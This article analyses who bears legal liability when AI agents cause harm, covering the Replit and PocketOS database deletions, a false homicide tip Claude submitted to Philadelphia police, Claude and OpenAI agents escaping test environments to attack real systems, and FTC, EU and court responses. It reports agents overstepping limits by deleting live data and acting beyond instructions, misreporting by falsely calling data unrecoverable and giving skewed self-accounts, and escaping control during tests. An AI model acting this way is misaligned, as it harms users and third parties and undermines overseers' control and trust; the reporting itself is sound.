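In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Replit is an online programming service. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,100 companies. The agent told him that he couldn't get the data back, but he restored it with Replit's rollback function.

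Lemkin would have had a weak claim against Replit. The terms that Treude examined seven months later required users to check the work of Replit's tools and to cover Replit's losses from their use of the platform. The data was also recovered, so Lemkin had little to claim for except lost time.

Replit did more than such terms required. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation. Lemkin had reported about $600 in extra charges in his first few days, so a refund would have covered far less than the cost of permanently losing a business database. Replit's product changes were more valuable. It began automatically separating test databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if the agent ignores an instruction.

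The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 involved several companies. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude, and Railway hosted the database. The agent found an access key with far broader permissions than its original purpose needed, and used it to delete the storage that held both the live data and the backups. Car rental businesses that relied on PocketOS lost recent bookings.

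Every company in this chain could blame another. PocketOS had left a powerful key where the agent could access it and had no recent copy of its data elsewhere. Railway had stored the backups with the data they were meant to protect, and its system deleted the data without asking for confirmation. Cursor and Anthropic had supplied an agent that broke its operating rules. PocketOS would normally have had to claim against Cursor, whose terms made the user responsible for validation, or against Railway, which could reply that it had obeyed a command sent with a valid key. The rental businesses had contracts only with PocketOS.

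Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, later said that the company had restored the data and changed the interface to delay deletions. As with Replit, the supplier's help was worth more to the customer than a damages claim under a low liability cap. But Lemkin's and Crane's complaints had both spread widely on social media. A buyer without an audience would be better off with a contract that requires the supplier to keep backups the agent cannot reach and to restore data from them within a fixed time.

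### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

People outside the contract can't ask for backups or a refund of fees. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had acted improperly on real websites, some run by federal, state and local agencies. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

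Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, falsely wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched a description, using a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam and never reached the investigators, and the police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

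The false tip resulted from a gap in Claude's instructions. Anthropic was having Claude invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A list of permitted actions would have closed this gap. Anthropic both built and ran the model, so nobody had to trace the responsible company through a supply chain.

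Claude sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The department called this delay unacceptable. If a contract had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, Anthropic would have breached it by taking nine days to tell the police, but the 72 days before discovery would not have counted. Such a deadline does little for victims if the company is slow to look for incidents.

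Anthropic had no such contract with the police. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires large developers to notify the state of certain safety incidents (Jacobs, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). The bill set a 15-day deadline (The Decoder, *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). But the law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it almost certainly would not cover a false tip in a spam folder. Even if it did, the report would go to the state rather than the victim.

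On the day Anthropic published its report, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

Even with prompt notice, few of the people affected would have had a claim worth bringing:

| Person or organisation | Possible claim | Main obstacle |
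|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia's police | The cost of handling a false report | No investigator acted on it, and many American courts don't let a city recover the ordinary cost of policing |
| An innocent man, if police had followed the tip to him | Negligence or defamation | The tip named nobody, and he would have to prove that Anthropic was careless |
| The owner of data that normally costs a fee | The unpaid fee | The sum may be too small to justify a lawsuit |
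| The owner of the server on which Claude ran commands | Damages under computer misuse law | The main federal law requires intentional access and, in most civil cases, at least $5,000 in losses |

Anthropic didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is sensible security practice, but it means people whose information is on those systems can't tell whether they have a reason to complain.

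### Hacks during security tests

Anthropic had already reported more serious cases in July and September, in which Claude attacked the systems of real organisations during cyber security tests that an outside company, Irregular, had built. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

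A victim could argue that both companies were careless, because Irregular had built the tests and Anthropic had supplied models without the monitoring and filters it adds to its public products. How the companies would share the cost would depend on the contract between them, to which the victim was not a party.

Disclosure took longer than in Philadelphia. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and published three cases a week later, the earliest from April. It then found a fourth from January, which it disclosed in September. In that case, Claude Opus 4.6 got into a stranger's machine, viewed one person's personal information and changed the system's settings, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. When Anthropic later questioned the model, 79% of its answers described the machine as a target built for the exercise,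 and the rest described it as a real machine that was still part of the exercise. The model never suggested that the machine probably belonged to an unrelated third party, so an investigator who relied on its account would have missed the victim.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent research organisation, investigate for at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. METR's findings could be better evidence for a victim than a company's account of its own mistakes.

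Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that once a victim files a criminal complaint, prosecutors must investigate and, if an offence is plausible, indict. His claim overstates the risk in the United States, where prosecutors can generally choose which cases to bring and would usually have to prove that someone at the company intended the access.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

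The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each 50-page subpoena covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. People at other AI companies, which the agency didn't name, received similar demands. The FTC has not publicly accused Anthropic or OpenAI of breaking the law.

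The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A break-in at another company may not fit that test well. Deception could be easier to prove if a company told customers that its agents had safeguards they lacked, which may be why the FTC asked for marketing material.

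Victims probably won't get money from an FTC inquiry. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main route to winning refunds for consumers in court. The FTC often settles data security cases with an order that requires a security programme and outside assessments, in many cases for 20 years. Under such an order, a safeguard that the company had chosen would become a legal duty, and the company could be fined for breaching it.

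### The European Commission and the research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the summer's hacks before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent questions and was assessing the replies.

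The companies may have a good defence. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers argue that it can't apply to models under test, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

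The Act's wording can support either side. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and a model attacking real companies is operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape from a simulation doesn't fit that definition well.

Another weakness of the official's interpretation is that the Act would apply only after an escape, too late to require the precautions that would have prevented it. Bloomberg's sources described another theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. The breach would then occur while the company could still prevent the escape, but this theory works only if the exclusion for research does not apply.

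The argument about unreleased models would not apply to every incident. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for months when it sent the false tip, although that case had no obvious effect in Europe. Timing could also be disputed, because the Commission gained its power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026, after the July hacks. A fine can reach 3% of a company's annual sales, but none of it would go to the organisations the agents attacked.

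### No ruling on who bears the loss

By early December 2026, no public court ruling or settlement had divided the loss from an AI agent's action among the companies involved. The closest lawsuit was filed on 29 September in San Francisco, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that had not itself been hacked by an agent, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico that somebody had to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

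LASST must first show that it has standing to sue, because California's unfair competition law requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The argument has some support in *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023), where the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can qualify if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission.

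The harder question may be what OpenAI knew. The complaint alleges that the company "knowingly and without permission" entered Hugging Face's computers or caused the entry, in breach of the state's computer crime law. It also relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But that section doesn't prove knowledge, and OpenAI could argue that it knowingly ran a test but did not knowingly cause a break-in.

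Even if LASST wins, the court won't decide who should pay for the damage. The group wants an order that keeps OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and changes the company's development practices, and the unfair competition law doesn't provide for damages.

In another case, in March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. The judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had refused the agent access, even though the customers had allowed it. This reasoning could help a website shut agents out, but the case concerned deliberate access and doesn't settle who pays when an authorised agent makes a mistake.

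Forecasts about liability rest on older cases and lawyers' opinions. A company is unlikely to escape liability merely because its agent acted alone, and courts will probably enforce many liability caps between businesses. It is much harder to predict how much testing a court will expect from a careful vendor, which of an agent's actions it will consider foreseeable, or how it will divide a loss between a vendor and a buyer who set the permissions badly.

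The lack of rulings also doesn't mean that vendors are safe from claims, because it may have other explanations. Lemkin and Crane got their data back, many vendors' contracts send disputes to private arbitration, and Hugging Face had agreed to be bought by Nvidia, a major supplier to AI companies. The first rulings may involve unusual claimants like LASST, or losses too large to settle quietly, so they may be a poor guide to an ordinary dispute over refunds. A buyer that gives up a warranty because it expects a court to provide the same protection is taking a considerable risk.

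### Why companies changed their safeguards

Dates help separate voluntary changes from those made under pressure. Anthropic stopped all its cyber security tests on 23 July, the day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. It stopped the process behind the false tip on the day it found the tip, more than a week before the police knew. No regulator had ordered either step. But Anthropic started the July review only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. That disclosure made it riskier for a competitor not to investigate.

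Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has added an automatic check that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic can remove this check at any time.

Replit and Railway responded to commercial pressure after a customer complained in public and other customers could see that the same thing might happen to them. OpenAI faced pressure that was partly political. It paused training of its latest models after cases involving US government websites became public, though no court or regulator had ordered it to. In September, Anthropic's chief executive and other technology leaders signed an agreement to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding".

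The restrictions on internet access that Anthropic announced on 9 October are harder to classify. Anthropic had found the problem itself, but by then the FTC was investigating, the police had published their criticism and the White House was demanding that companies secure their systems. Anthropic has warned investors that the FTC's inquiry could lead to changes in the design of its models. If the FTC ordered such changes, Anthropic couldn't reverse them without the agency's consent.
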